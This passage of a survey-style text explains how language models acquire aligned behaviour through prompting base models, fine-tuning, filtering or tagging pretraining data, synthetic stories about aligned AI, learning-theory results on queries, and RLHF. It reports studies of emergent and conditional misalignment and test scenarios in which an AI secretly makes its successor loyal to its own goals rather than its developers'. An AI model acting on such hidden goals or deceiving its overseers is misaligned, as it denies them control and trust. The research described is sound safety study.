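A model straight out of pretraining is called a base model. If a user asks it a question, it may repeat the question or add more questions, since documents often continue that way. Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, tested whether a good prompt alone could turn base models into assistants. Without changing the models themselves, they put the same 1,011 tokens of text before every request, describing a helpful, honest and harmless assistant and then giving three sample questions with answers.

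GPT-4 and ChatGPT then graded replies to 1,000 requests on a scale of 1 to 5. Meta's base model Llama-2-70b averaged 4.74 with the prompt, while the version Meta trained with RLHF averaged 4.67. The much smaller Llama-2-7b averaged 4.33 with the prompt, slightly below its RLHF version at 4.47.

The most relevant grades here are for safety, measured on 200 requests that invite harm. Llama-2-70b scored 1.50 with a bare template and 4.96 with the full prompt, close to the RLHF version's 5.00. A thousand tokens can't teach a model much about harm, so it must have learned most of what it knew about harm from its pretraining text. When Lin and colleagues kept only the prompt's general description of good conduct and one harmless example about renewable energy, the model still scored 4.88, so it could apply the description to requests it didn't cover.

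People still had to write the description, however. Lin and colleagues adapted it from the one Meta supplies with its RLHF-trained models, and they imitated the style of ChatGPT and GPT-4 in the sample answers. One sample answer was a carefully worded reply to a user who asks how to torture a friend who stole money. Plain question-and-answer examples helped far less, raising Llama-2-7b's safety score only from 1.57 to 1.97. The models had learned many ways to respond to a harmful request from their pretraining text, and people chose which one the models should use.

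Lin and colleagues also compared the models token by token, and found that at 77.7% of positions in replies by the chat version of Llama-2-7b, the base model ranked the same token first. They concluded that alignment training is largely superficial, because most of the differences were in stylistic words. But those words included "sorry" and "cannot", and a single such token can decide whether a model refuses. At each position, the base model was also given the chat model's reply so far, so it was often continuing an answer that had already started well.

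Later tests were less favourable. *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2024) compared nine prompted base models with the versions their developers had tuned, using MT-Bench, in which GPT-4 grades answers to a question and a follow-up out of 10. The tuned version had the higher average every time. The gap was only 0.09 points for Llama-2-70b, but the base version of GPT-4 averaged 6.50 against 8.99 for the released model. Most of that gap came from the follow-up questions, on which the base version scored 5.04 and the released model 9.03.

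Sample conversations with two turns narrowed the gap, raising Llama-3.1-8B's follow-up score from 5.31 to 6.44, compared with 7.73 for the tuned version. Adding more examples stopped helping after 10 to 30. Zhao and colleagues also found that part of the original success came from how each token was selected. With no examples, one base model scored 6.61 on first questions when it always output the most probable token, against 7.00 with the full prompt. MT-Bench tests helpfulness rather than harm, so these results don't overturn the safety scores.

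*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) offers a way to reconcile the findings. It measures how long a program must be to get good performance from a model. Models with further training need much shorter programs than base models to reach the same strong performance. On this account, pretraining provides most of the abilities, and later training makes them easier to reach. How easily they can be reached matters a great deal for safety, because a user who wants something harmful will not supply the prompt that makes the model refuse.

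### Training on good answers

Supervised fine-tuning trains a base model further on demonstrations, which are requests paired with good answers. The model again learns to predict the next token, so demonstrations are like text vetted to include only good examples.

*From Demonstrations to Rewards* points to a weakness of this method. During training the model always continues the demonstrator's text, but in use it continues its own. Once it has written something odd, it is in a situation the demonstrations may not cover, and the theoretical bound on its accumulated error grows with the square of the length of the text. The paper's remedy is to bring in the model's own outputs without asking anyone to judge them:

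1. The model writes its own answer to each request that has a demonstration.
2. A reward model learns to score the demonstration above the model's answer.
3. Reinforcement learning trains the model to earn higher scores, and the cycle repeats.

An earlier method, self-play fine-tuning (SPIN), uses the same kind of pairs but has no separate reward model.

Nobody has checked that the rejected answers in these pairs are bad. The method assumes an answer is worse because the model wrote it. If the demonstrations lack some kind of answer, training makes that kind less likely, whether it is forbidden or only rare. Training has nothing more to teach once the reward model can no longer distinguish the model's answers from the demonstrations, so the method can at best produce a good imitation of the demonstrators.

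In the first experiment, a model with one billion parameters was trained to summarise posts. In comparisons judged by GPT-4o, its summaries beat those of a 6.9-billion-parameter model 24% of the time after ordinary fine-tuning and 33% with the new method. But the larger model had been trained with RLHF and had also written the 10,000 demonstrations, so the smaller model learned indirectly from human preferences.

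The second experiment used Mistral-7B, an open model, and UltraChat, a collection of dialogues generated by ChatGPT. Two rounds of the method raised the model's MT-Bench score from 5.37 to 6.60. With SPIN, the score reached 6.16 after one round and fell to 3.29 after the second.

The reward model's results are less encouraging. On a benchmark that tests whether it can pick the better of two replies, its overall accuracy rose from 55.9% to 69.8%, but its accuracy on safety questions fell from 62.2% to 48.9%, which is no better than guessing. This is probably because the pairs contained little information about harm. If the demonstration and the model's answer are both harmless, the reward model cannot learn what to refuse from the difference between them.

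Checking that each demonstration is acceptable is also not enough, because a model can learn an answer without learning which situation it belongs to. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) describes models that gave unsafe or discriminatory replies after fine-tuning on data that was acceptable in its original context.

### Changing the pretraining text

The simplest change is to remove bad text. In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023), a toxicity filter removed about 9% of the Pile, a large public corpus. With the filter, the model's score for continuing harmless prompts in a toxic way fell from 44.4 to 39.9, but the model became slightly worse at recognising toxic text.

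In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) found that filtering can backfire. They trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on web text that AI models had graded for harmfulness from 0 to 5, following the researchers' written instructions. They then fine-tuned each model on data that included examples of refusals, and finally trained it on mathematics problems, because even harmless extra training can weaken safe behaviour. The table gives the share of harmful requests that the models complied with after all this training.

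| Pretraining text | Harmful requests complied with |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 38.8% |
| Only pages with grade 0 | 43.8% |
| Adding milder harmful pages, rewritten to explain the harm | 33.6% |
| Adding dialogues in which an assistant refuses | 25.1% |
| Adding moral education | 20.0% |
| Adding warning tags to harmful passages | 8.4% |

Maini and colleagues think the filtered model did worse because it was never trained on unsafe material and so never learned how to respond to it. But the grade-0 pages were also a narrower selection of text, which may have hurt the model in other ways.

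The tags build on 2023 work by Korbak and colleagues, who pretrained much smaller models on text annotated with preference scores and got less toxic output than fine-tuning produced. Maini and colleagues inserted a special warning token at random positions in harmful passages. When the trained model writes a reply, the software considers several continuations at each step and discards the half most likely to lead to the token. This training text is close to a labelled stream, but its labels are a classifier's estimates instead of the ground truth. Adding the tags only during fine-tuning worked much less well, leaving compliance at about 30%.

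In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested more directly whether bad text can be useful. They kept the amount of clean text constant and added posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse, up to 25% of the training text. When 4chan posts made up 10%, the toxicity score of their one-billion-parameter model rose from 41.4 to 49.5 out of 100, but the toxicity was easier to remove. Li and colleagues used examples labelled by people to find the parts of the network that distinguish toxic text, then adjusted their activity while the model wrote. A weak adjustment lowered the score to 16.3 for the model trained with 10% 4chan text and to 36.3 for the model trained only on clean text. A strong adjustment lowered the 4chan-trained model's score to 2.6 but made it clearly worse at predicting ordinary text.

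The 4chan posts made the model better at recognising toxic text and also more likely to write it. A model's knowledge of a norm is therefore poor evidence that the model will follow it. The knowledge became useful only when people decided to steer the model away from toxicity, and the same technique could have steered the model towards it.

Bad text in pretraining can also make a model more likely to misbehave after later training. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) used an artificial dataset to study emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly in unrelated areas. On the hardest task, more exposure to misaligned responses during pretraining roughly doubled emergent misalignment, from about 7% to 15%. On the easiest task, it made little difference.

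Even a perfectly safe corpus might not be enough. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) argues that models can combine harmless things they have read into something harmful. It proposes inserting short reflections on safety every few hundred tokens in the training text, so that the model learns to assess text as well as continue it. These reflections add more written judgments to the corpus, and somebody has to decide what those judgments should be.

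### Stories about well-behaved AI

Human text also includes descriptions of AI systems, often behaving badly. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether models learn this behaviour from such text. They pretrained four models with 6.9 billion parameters, each on about 550 billion tokens. They trained one on ordinary web text and another on text filtered to remove most discussion of AI. For the other two, they added about 1% synthetic documents, such as news articles and stories, to the ordinary text. AI systems behaved badly in the documents for one model and well in those for the other.

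In the test questions, the model was an AI assistant choosing between two actions. For example, an AI designing its successor could make the successor loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the AI's own goals. The synthetic documents covered situations like those in the first of two sets of questions, but not those in the second, held-out set.

| Pretraining text | Misaligned choices, covered questions | Misaligned choices, held-out questions |
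|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Stories of misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Stories of aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

Filtering helped here but hurt in the experiment by Maini and colleagues. The results are compatible because the filters removed different things and the tests measured different behaviour. Removing stories about treacherous AI gives a model fewer bad examples to imitate when it plays an AI, whereas a model trained without any harmful material may be unprepared when a user asks for it.

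The result on the held-out questions is the stronger evidence. For each covered question there were about 2,800 documents in which an AI took the aligned action, so the model had almost been taught the answers. But Claude Opus 4.5 wrote both sets of questions, and they deal with similar dangers. The questions also spell out both options, and a model that picks the better one might not think of it unprompted. Tice and colleagues acknowledge that their models are too weak for realistic tests in which an AI acts over many steps. They could also afford only one training run for each condition.

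Adding the documents only late in training works almost as well as including them throughout. With half a billion tokens of synthetic text added in the last 1% of pretraining, the model made misaligned choices 15.2% of the time after post-training, compared with 13.2% when such documents were present throughout. Trying the method on an existing model therefore takes little compute. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) found that the best time to start the interventions in *Safety Pretraining* depends on how the model will generate text. With ordinary generation, it was often best to start after 20% to 60% of pretraining. The paper shares authors with *Safety Pretraining*, so it is not an independent replication.

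In these experiments, people choose which actions count as aligned. This choice is explicit in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026), which generates up to a billion tokens of training text from a short specification of the fact, rule or motivation that the model should learn. The model sees no labels, but whoever writes the specification decides what is acceptable.

### Comparisons with preference training

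Tice and colleagues also gave all four models the same post-training: supervised fine-tuning, then direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse replies without a separate reward model. On the covered questions, the model with ordinary pretraining still made misaligned choices 34% of the time, even with a prompt telling it to be helpful, honest and harmless. The model trained on text about aligned AI did so 9% of the time, the same as before post-training.

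On this test, training on the right documents had a larger effect than preference training. But the comparison favours the documents, because they dealt with deception and power-seeking, as the test questions did, while the safety examples in post-training were mostly about toxic language and dangerous requests. Tice and colleagues warn that this mismatch complicates any direct comparison.

Li and colleagues' results suggest the opposite. For the model trained on clean text, supervised fine-tuning lowered the toxicity score only from 41.4 to 39.3, and DPO lowered it to 38.9. For the model whose training data was 10% 4chan text, fine-tuning lowered the score from 49.5 to 37.6, and DPO lowered it to 27.5. Preference pairs were much more effective than demonstrations when the model already represented toxicity well. However, the two methods used different data, so the preferences may not account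 for the whole difference.

A more recent paper, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), studied a far more capable model, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training. Claude Sonnet 5 tried to fix the model's alignment failures. It could create training data but not change the training method. In about 60 hours it tested more than 50 solutions, and the best scored nearly as well on alignment as the finished Claude Opus 4.8.

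This shows how much the choice of data can achieve, but the process still relied on feedback. Claude Sonnet 5 could see how well each attempt had worked and use the results to design the next one. Information about the model's outputs therefore shaped the data, even if no single training example was a judgement of an output. The same happens, more slowly, whenever researchers try several datasets and publish the one that works best.

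Developers can combine data filtering with safety training. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Beam's developers filtered sexual content and sensitive personal data out of the pretraining text. They then trained a separate model on safety, using supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and transferred what it had learned to the final model.

### Ordinary and unusual requests

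Most of these experiments test whether a model recognises a norm or follows it on fairly ordinary requests. Success at one does not ensure success at the other. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) had an AI read training data and predict which examples would cause misalignment. Removing those examples from datasets such as UltraChat usually improved the trained models' answers to multiple-choice questions, but it was unclear whether this helped in open conversation.

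Good behaviour is harder still to train for unusual requests. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) started with versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 that had become broadly misaligned after fine-tuning on insecure computer code. The more they were then fine-tuned on helpful, honest and harmless answers, the fewer misaligned replies they gave to standard test questions. But even after the largest amount of good data, the misalignment persisted when a system prompt about coding came before the same kind of test, so an evaluator who used only the standard questions would have missed it.

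Other results fit this pattern. Right after safety fine-tuning, all the models in *Safety Pretraining* refused almost every harmful request. Training on mathematics then made the conventionally pretrained model comply with such requests nearly four times as often, while the model with safety pretraining changed little. The stories about aligned AI did not protect models against emergent misalignment. When Li and colleagues used an automated search for prompts that break a model's defences, the prompts succeeded 38.5% of the time even against their best combination of toxic pretraining and strong steering.

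These failures do not show that feedback on the models' outputs would have done better. Maini and colleagues note that adversarial prompts also defeat models trained with RLHF. To isolate the effect of feedback, researchers would have to give two copies of a model the same pretraining and the same information about what is acceptable, but give only one of them feedback on its outputs.

### What would count against the theorem

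The impossibility theorem rules out only guaranteed success in every case, so it is consistent with good average behaviour. An experiment tests one model, trained on one corpus, on a finite sample of requests. If a model handles 200 harmful requests without failing, we can be 95% confident that it fails on fewer than about 1.5% of such requests. Showing with the same confidence that it fails on fewer than one in a billion would take about three billion tests without a failure. Even then, the result would apply only to requests drawn from the same source.

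Failures don't confirm the theorem either. A model may misbehave because it is small or badly trained, even if its training text contained all the information it needed.

Experiments could still show that the theorem's hard cases rarely matter in practice, as Johnson argued about children. Researchers would first collect outputs that people reject on reflection, and hide them from everyone who chooses the training text or writes the prompts. They would then train one model on text alone, and an identical model on the same text plus correct verdicts on its own outputs. If attackers found no more failures in the first model than in the second, however long they searched, and this held for many kinds of prohibition, then human text and current training methods would be supplying the assumptions that the theorem leaves out.

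None of these experiments comes close to that. Tice and colleagues took a step towards it by using held-out questions, but those questions were about the same kinds of danger as their documents. Even if the training succeeded completely, researchers would still have to judge the first model's outputs to find out that it had.

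## What testing outputs against the ground truth adds

Verdicts on a model's outputs can show developers how well training has worked, but a learner can also use them to find out what to avoid. The argument that it has to learn this way runs as follows:

1. Acceptable text does not always reveal whether a missing output is forbidden or merely late. The withholding argument proves this for every collection that violates Angluin's condition.
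2. A correct verdict on an output settles whether that output is acceptable. This is true by definition, because the verdict comes from the ground truth.
3. A learner that generates will produce outputs that were not in its text, since generation means producing something new.
4. Therefore, the learner can find out which outputs to avoid only by trying some and receiving verdicts on them.

The premises are sound, but they don't fully support the conclusion. They show that the learner may need to be told whether an output is right when the text doesn't settle it, but not that the learner must choose or produce that output itself.

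### Labels that arrive and labels the learner asks for

A labelled stream is enough for detection and identification in every countable collection, even though the learner doesn't choose the order. Ground-truth queries are also enough for identification, and the proof in *Language Generation in the Limit*, Bai and colleagues' paper on noise and feedback, makes almost no use of the learner's freedom to choose its questions. In round t, the learner asks about output number t, whatever the earlier answers were, then guesses the first candidate that agrees with all the examples and answers so far. In effect, its questions produce a labelled stream in numerical order.

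A learner with a labelled stream can also imitate one that asks about outputs. When the questioner would ask about an output x, the imitator repeats its own last guess until x appears with its label. The stream includes every output, so x eventually appears. If the questioner's guesses are right from some point on, the imitator's are too.

Identification and detection in the limit can therefore require labels, but they never require choosing what gets labelled. That choice matters for how long they take, which may be extremely long.

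### What choosing saves

Suppose every output has a score from 0 to 1, such as a recommended dose as a fraction of some maximum, and an output is acceptable if its score is below an unknown cutoff. The learner knows that 0 is acceptable and 1 is not. It can ask about 0.5, then about 0.25 or 0.75 depending on the answer, halving the interval that contains the cutoff with each question. After 10 questions the interval is 1/1,024 long, so if the learner uses the lower end as its guess for the cutoff, it misjudges less than 0.1% of the range of scores.

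If the learner instead receives labelled scores drawn evenly at random, it can guess that the cutoff is the highest score marked acceptable. Its error exceeds 0.001 only if no example falls in the stretch of length 0.001 just below the cutoff. Each example has a 0.999 probability of missing that stretch, so the probability that all m examples miss it is 0.999ᵐ. That probability falls to 5% when m = ln 0.05 / ln 0.999, which is about 3,000. For an error of one in a million, the learner needs 20 chosen questions or about 3 million random labels.

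Choosing which outputs to test helps much less when at most one output is forbidden. Suppose the learner knows that the forbidden output, if there is one, is among the first 1,000. Until it finds that number, every answer is the same and rules out only one candidate, so it cannot improve its order along the way and may need all 1,000 questions. If the numbers were instead drawn at random from the 1,000, it would need about 3,000 labels to have a 95% chance of seeing the forbidden one. Choosing cuts the number of labels from about 3,000 to 1,000 here, compared with 3,000 to 10 in the cutoff example. If the forbidden number could be any number n, a learner that asks in numerical order may have to test every output up to n.

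When the rule is a cutoff, a verdict on one score helps predict the verdicts on many others, but when the rule forbids a single number, testing one number gives almost no information about the rest. Prohibitions that follow a pattern are more like the cutoff, and arbitrary exceptions are more like the forbidden number.

Active learning is the branch of machine learning that studies learners that choose which examples get labelled. Hanneke, Kamath and colleagues (2018), in *Actively Avoiding Nonsense in Generative Models*, note that it usually aims to reduce the number of examples needed rather than to expand what can be learned. They also cite a result by Feldman that, without assumptions about the source of the data, asking questions doesn't let a learner learn anything it couldn't learn from random labelled examples.

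A teacher who already knows the answer can choose examples better than the learner can. If 7 is forbidden, the teacher can rule it out with one label. Mansouri and colleagues study teachers who may only show acceptable examples. They find that for any finite collection of candidates, one well-chosen example is enough for a learner to generate with certainty. This works because the groups of candidates that include K and have only finitely many outputs in common share a finite number of outputs in total, so K, which is infinite, has a member that is not among them. Once the learner has seen that member, the remaining candidates must share infinitely many outputs, all of which are safe because K is one of those candidates.

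In the earlier example of two candidates with exactly a million outputs in common, an adversary can show the shared million first, but a teacher avoids this delay by starting with an output that only K contains. For some families of regular languages, one chosen example is enough, while the number of examples needed in a bad order grows doubly exponentially with the number of candidates.

A developer can only be this kind of teacher for failures that somebody already knows about. Someone has to search for the others, and the model's actual outputs are a good place to look.

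### Testing what a model produces

Labels that don't come from testing a model may rarely cover the mistakes it makes. Hanneke and colleagues imagine a model trained on poems by four-year-olds and articles from the *Annals of Mathematics*. It might learn the articles' style without learning to write valid proofs. The journal doesn't publish faulty imitations of its articles labeled as faulty, so those labels are most likely to come from testing the model.

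Suppose a kind of error appears in 1% of a model's outputs but in only one in a billion items in a labelled collection. Testing about 300 of the model's outputs gives a 95% chance of catching the error. The collection would need about 3 billion items to give the same chance.

Hanneke and colleagues formalize this kind of testing as a learning problem. The learner receives random valid examples and can query an invalidity oracle to find out whether any given output is invalid. For mathematical formulas written in LaTeX, for example, the program that typesets them could serve as the oracle.

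The learner also has a family Q of possible models, each of which is a probability distribution over outputs. This is different from a candidate collection. Q lists the models the learner might use, and the theorems assume nothing about the shape of the valid set. For a model q, let Inv(q) be the probability that its output is invalid, and let Loss(q) be its average penalty, between 0 and M, for giving low probabilities to valid examples. OPT is the lowest loss of any model in Q that never produces anything invalid. The learner must return a model q̂ with

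Loss(q̂) ≤ OPT + ε₁ and Inv(q̂) ≤ ε₂,

where ε₁ and ε₂ are small tolerances. So the learner has to cover the valid examples nearly as well as the best faultless model in Q, while almost never producing anything invalid.

The number of questions needed depends on what the learner may return. A "proper" learner must return a member of Q, which can take a very large number of questions. In the simplest example, every model in Q outputs 0 half the time and some other number i the rest of the time. The valid examples the learner sees are all 0, and every other number is invalid except one hidden number. To return a good member of Q, the learner has to find the hidden number, which may mean testing nearly every other number. An "improper" learner can return a model outside Q, so it can return one that always outputs 0.

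In a second example, each output is a combination of features from a list of d. Combinations of fewer than d/6 features are always valid. Larger ones are valid only if all their features come from a hidden list of d/3 features. The features could be ingredients, for instance, that are harmless in small combinations but dangerous in larger ones unless every ingredient is on the hidden list.

The valid examples contain one feature each and give no information about the list. The answer to a question is always "valid" for small combinations of features and always "invalid" for combinations of more than d/3. Hanneke and colleagues construct a set of e^(d/216) possible lists so that a question about any combination between these sizes can concern at most one list. A proper learner therefore needs a number of questions that grows exponentially with d. With 10,000 features, there are about 10²⁰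 lists to search.

An improper learner needs far fewer. It proceeds as follows:

1. It picks the model in Q that best fits the valid examples and cannot produce any output already known to be invalid.
2. It draws outputs from that model and asks the oracle about each one.
3. If none is invalid, it returns the model. Otherwise it adds the invalid outputs to its list and goes back to the first step.
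4. If no model has passed after a set number of rounds, it picks one of the rounds at random and filters that round's model. The filter lets an output through only if the model from some later round could also produce it, and otherwise substitutes an output known to be valid.

The filter works because every later model had to avoid all the invalid outputs found in the chosen round. If a later model shared many invalid outputs with the chosen one, the tests would almost certainly have found one of them and ruled that model out. The filter also blocks few valid examples. It blocks one only if the learner happens to pick the last round whose model could produce it, so with R rounds the filter blocks at most 1/R of the valid examples on average.

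The number of questions is proportional to (M²/ε₁²ε₂) log |Q|, where |Q| is the number of models in the family. Squaring the number of models only doubles the number of questions. Halving ε₂, the permitted rate of invalid outputs, also doubles the number of questions, and a permitted rate of zero would require infinitely many.

The bound depends on all these questions being about outputs that the current model has just produced. No such bound could hold for labels from an unrelated source, because they might never include the outputs that this model gets wrong. The learner finds out enough about the boundary between valid and invalid outputs to produce valid ones nearly all the time, but it never finds the whole boundary. Similarly, a generator can stay inside K without identifying it.

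### How many questions a generator needs

A learner that can ask whether an output is acceptable before producing it can avoid mistakes altogether. In the forbidden-number example, no learner can be guaranteed to avoid the forbidden number without asking, but one that can ask can propose a new number and move on to the next if the answer is no. This works for any infinite K, because the learner can go through all possible outputs until it finds a new one that is acceptable. It needs neither text nor a list of candidates. But it needs a verdict on every output for as long as it is in use, because it has learned nothing that would let it work without the tests.

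Charikar and Pabbaraju introduced a model in which the learner sees one example in each round, may ask one question, and then produces an output. Bai and colleagues prove that if a learner can generate a collection using a number of questions with a limit fixed in advance, another learner can generate it without asking any.

In the proof, the second learner imitates the first and answers its questions from the text. It answers yes if the output has already appeared and no otherwise. After each new example, it restarts the whole run with updated answers. An answer can change from no to yes when the output appears, which may lead to different questions later in the run. But the number of questions is limited, so there are only finitely many sequences of answers, and the second learner never returns to one it has abandoned. The answers therefore eventually stop changing. They must then be correct,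 because if the answer for an acceptable output were no, that output would eventually appear in the text and change the answer. From then on, the second learner does what the first would do.

The same imitation works for identification and detection, not only generation. So if a learner cannot establish in the limit from text alone whether any output is forbidden, a fixed budget of questions cannot help it do so.

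For generation, unlimited questions help only with uncountable collections, because Kleinberg and Mullainathan's algorithm already handles every countable one. Suppose the outputs are the integers, and the learner knows that at least one of two things is true: all negative numbers are acceptable, or all numbers above some unknown point are. Any other number may or may not be acceptable. Bai and colleagues show that no learner can generate from text alone in this case. Whenever the learner tries a new large number, the adversary leaves that number out for good and shows one more negative number. If this goes on forever, all the negative numbers are acceptable, and the learner has made infinitely many mistakes.

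The problem is easy if the learner can ask questions. It asks whether −1, −2, −3 and so on are acceptable, and produces negative numbers as long as every answer is yes. If an answer is no, not all negative numbers are acceptable, so sufficiently large numbers must be acceptable, and the learner produces larger and larger numbers from then on.

For countable collections, questions mainly help with other properties developers want, such as a model that stops changing. In the forbidden-number example, a learner without questions can never settle on a fixed range of outputs. With questions, it can allow every number until it gets a no, then exclude that one number. Its range changes at most once and ends up equal to K. Mansouri and colleagues prove that whenever a learner with questions can generate at all, some learner with questions can do so with a range that eventually stops changing.

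### Using questions to remove harmful text

Correct answers also remove much of the difficulty caused by harmful human writing. A learner that has to produce members of T∖H, the human-written strings that are not harmful, may see a string among the human writing long before seeing it among the harmful strings. Anastasopoulos and colleagues point out that Kleinberg and Mullainathan's algorithm then fails, because it rules out the correct candidate, T∖H, when it sees such a string.

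Suppose instead that the learner can test whether each human-written string is harmful as soon as it arrives. It discards the harmful strings and keeps the rest. Every string it keeps belongs to T∖H, and every member of T∖H eventually arrives and passes the test. The kept strings therefore form a positive-only text for T∖H, so ordinary generation applies if that set is infinite.

The other conditions of the theorem hold too. There are countably many pairs of one candidate for T and one for H, so the infinite sets they produce form a countable collection. The learner can test whether a string belongs to one of these sets by checking that it is in the candidate for T and not in the candidate for H. There may be no program that determines which of the sets are infinite, so this shows that a successful learner exists but not how to build one.

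Testing makes safe generation possible in the earlier example where it was impossible. In that example, people write all the positive numbers, and either the odd numbers above some unknown n are safe, or no positive number is safe and all the negative numbers are. A learner that can test numbers can produce negative numbers until an odd number in the text passes, and then produce only larger odd numbers. The adversary could previously keep raising n, but now can't raise it past the number that passed. If no odd number ever passes, the negative numbers were the right choice.

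This method needs a label of harmful or harmless for every string in the text. The learner does not have to choose anything, so a corpus that was already labeled would work just as well. A corpus of a billion documents would need a billion correct labels. One harmful string labeled harmless would eliminate the correct candidate again, unless the learner used a version of the algorithm that tolerates errors.

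The method is not enough when T∖H is finite or empty. Anastasopoulos and colleagues then require the learner to settle on ⊥, the symbol for no safe output remaining. Suppose all odd numbers are harmful and no even number is. People write all the odd numbers, along with either every even number or only those up to some limit. After seeing 2 and many odd numbers, the learner has to decide whether more even numbers are coming. The adversary waits until the learner outputs ⊥, then shows 4, waits for ⊥ again, shows 6, and so on. The learner either fails to output ⊥ when nothing safe is left, or outputs ⊥ infinitely often when infinitely many safe numbers remain.

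The learner has to ask whether 4 is in T∖H before 4 has appeared in the text. Asking whether 4 is harmful does not help, because 4 is harmless whether or not people write it. If the learner asks whether 2, 4, 6 and so on are in T∖H, in order, the first no reveals the limit. More generally, a learner that can ask about membership in T∖H can identify that set in any countable collection. If it also knows which candidates are finite, it can tell when to output ⊥.

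### Why the tests may never yield a certificate

All these successes are in the limit, so the learner may be right without being able to tell. Certifiable generation requires a certificate, which is a justified declaration of success. Mansouri and colleagues prove that questions can give the learner one exactly when every candidate has a finite set of verdicts, positive or negative, such that all the candidates that agree with those verdicts share infinitely many outputs.

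A learner can reach such verdicts if it knows that exactly one number is forbidden. If it asks about 7 and learns that 7 is forbidden, it can certify every other number. Without asking questions, it could never certify anything, because any number missing from the text might be the forbidden one.

If the candidates also include L₀, in which every number is acceptable, the learner can still get a certificate by finding the forbidden number, if there is one. If there isn't, it can keep asking forever without getting a certificate. After a million answers of "acceptable", the remaining candidates are L₀ and an Lₙ for each untested number n. The only outputs they all share are the million the learner has already tested.

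Even collections that a learner can identify from text alone may have this problem. In an example from Mansouri and colleagues, which has the same structure as the earlier one, the text includes the sentence "n is forbidden" whenever n is forbidden. The learner is right in the limit, but if nothing is forbidden, it can never certify this, even by asking questions. Each answer, whether about a number or a sentence, settles the status of only one number, and infinitely many remain.

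Detection has the same asymmetry. The detector that Karbasi and colleagues use for labelled streams never withdraws a flag, but it can always later flag a model it had judged aligned. Hanneke and colleagues write that nobody can in practice be certain that a model's rate of invalid output is zero.

A finite number of tests can prove that no forbidden output remains only if the learner already knows how results for tested outputs relate to untested ones. For example, if outputs are acceptable up to some unknown cutoff score, one test showing that the highest-scoring output is acceptable proves that all of them are. In the forbidden-number example, finding that some numbers are acceptable doesn't show that any other number is, so the next number may still be forbidden after a million clean tests.

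## How reinforcement learning from human feedback supplies labels

RLHF also tests a finite number of a model's outputs, but people supply the answers, usually by comparing outputs. The classic description is *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI turned GPT-3, which had only been pretrained, into InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT.

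### The InstructGPT recipe

Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors as labellers and trained the model in three steps:

1. Labellers wrote good answers to about 13,000 prompts, and supervised fine-tuning trained GPT-3 to imitate them.
2. For each of about 33,000 prompts, labellers ranked between four and nine answers that the models had produced. A separate reward model learned to predict the rankings.
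3. The model answered prompts from a set of about 31,000, and the reward model scored the answers. Reinforcement learning then adjusted the model to earn higher scores. No person judged any answer in this step.

A ranking of four answers contains 6 pairs and a ranking of nine contains 36, so the second step produced somewhere between 200,000 and 1.2 million comparisons. If r(x, y) is the score for answer y to prompt x, the reward model assumes that

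P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ).

Equal scores mean labellers are equally likely to prefer either answer. A difference of 1 means they prefer the higher-scoring answer 73% of the time, and a difference of 5 means 99.3%. Training adjusts the scores to make the labellers' actual choices as probable as possible.

The third step maximises the average of

r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x)/π_base(y|x)).

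Here π(y|x) is the probability that the model in training gives to answer y, and π_base(y|x) is the probability under the starting model from the first step. The second term penalizes moving away from the starting model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Without this penalty, the model could drift towards strange answers that the reward model overrates.

Labellers preferred the answers of the largest InstructGPT model to those of GPT-3 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3 had a prompt with worked examples. They even preferred InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to GPT-3 with 175 billion. When the answer was supposed to use only information in the prompt, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. The gains on harm were smaller. InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when the prompt asked for respectful language, but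 had no advantage otherwise.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes RLHF as now one part of a longer training process. Supervised fine-tuning still comes first, and RLHF and related methods then adjust the model to human preferences. The newest part is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the model's output, such as the answer to a mathematics problem. This check is much closer to a ground-truth query than a human ranking is, but it only works for questions a program can settle, such as whether code runs correctly, and not for questions such as whether the person asking should have that code.

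### How the recipe fits the formal model

In RLHF, a labeller ranks a group of answers to one prompt, whereas a ground-truth query would return the correct verdict on a single output. The answers are randomly sampled from the model, so nobody picks the most informative ones for the labeller to rank.

The reward model learns from the labellers' rankings. In the third step, the language model learns from the reward model's scores for its outputs, which estimate what labellers prefer. Those preferences are themselves an estimate of what is acceptable.

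The number of human judgements is also limited. Bai and colleagues proved that a learner allowed a fixed number of questions, even if all are answered correctly, can generate only the collections it could generate from text alone. If RLHF achieves more than that, it must be because the reward model can correctly score answers that no labeller has seen.

Reward models predict labellers' choices on ordinary prompts fairly well. Ouyang and colleagues divided their labellers into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models predicted the choices of labellers in those four groups 72.4% of the time and the choices of the remaining group 69.6% of the time. Labellers agreed with one another only about 73% of the time, so the models had little room to do better. More than 96% of the training data was in English, yet InstructGPT could often follow instructions in other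 languages.

InstructGPT handled other prompts less well. When a user asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it offered several theories. Ouyang and colleagues suspect this happened because few training prompts contained a false premise. Asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin, the model answered that nobody can accurately predict it. The labellers had instructions to reward answers that admit uncertainty, and the reward model had probably learned to favour hedging even when the answer is obvious.

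### Comparisons are not verdicts

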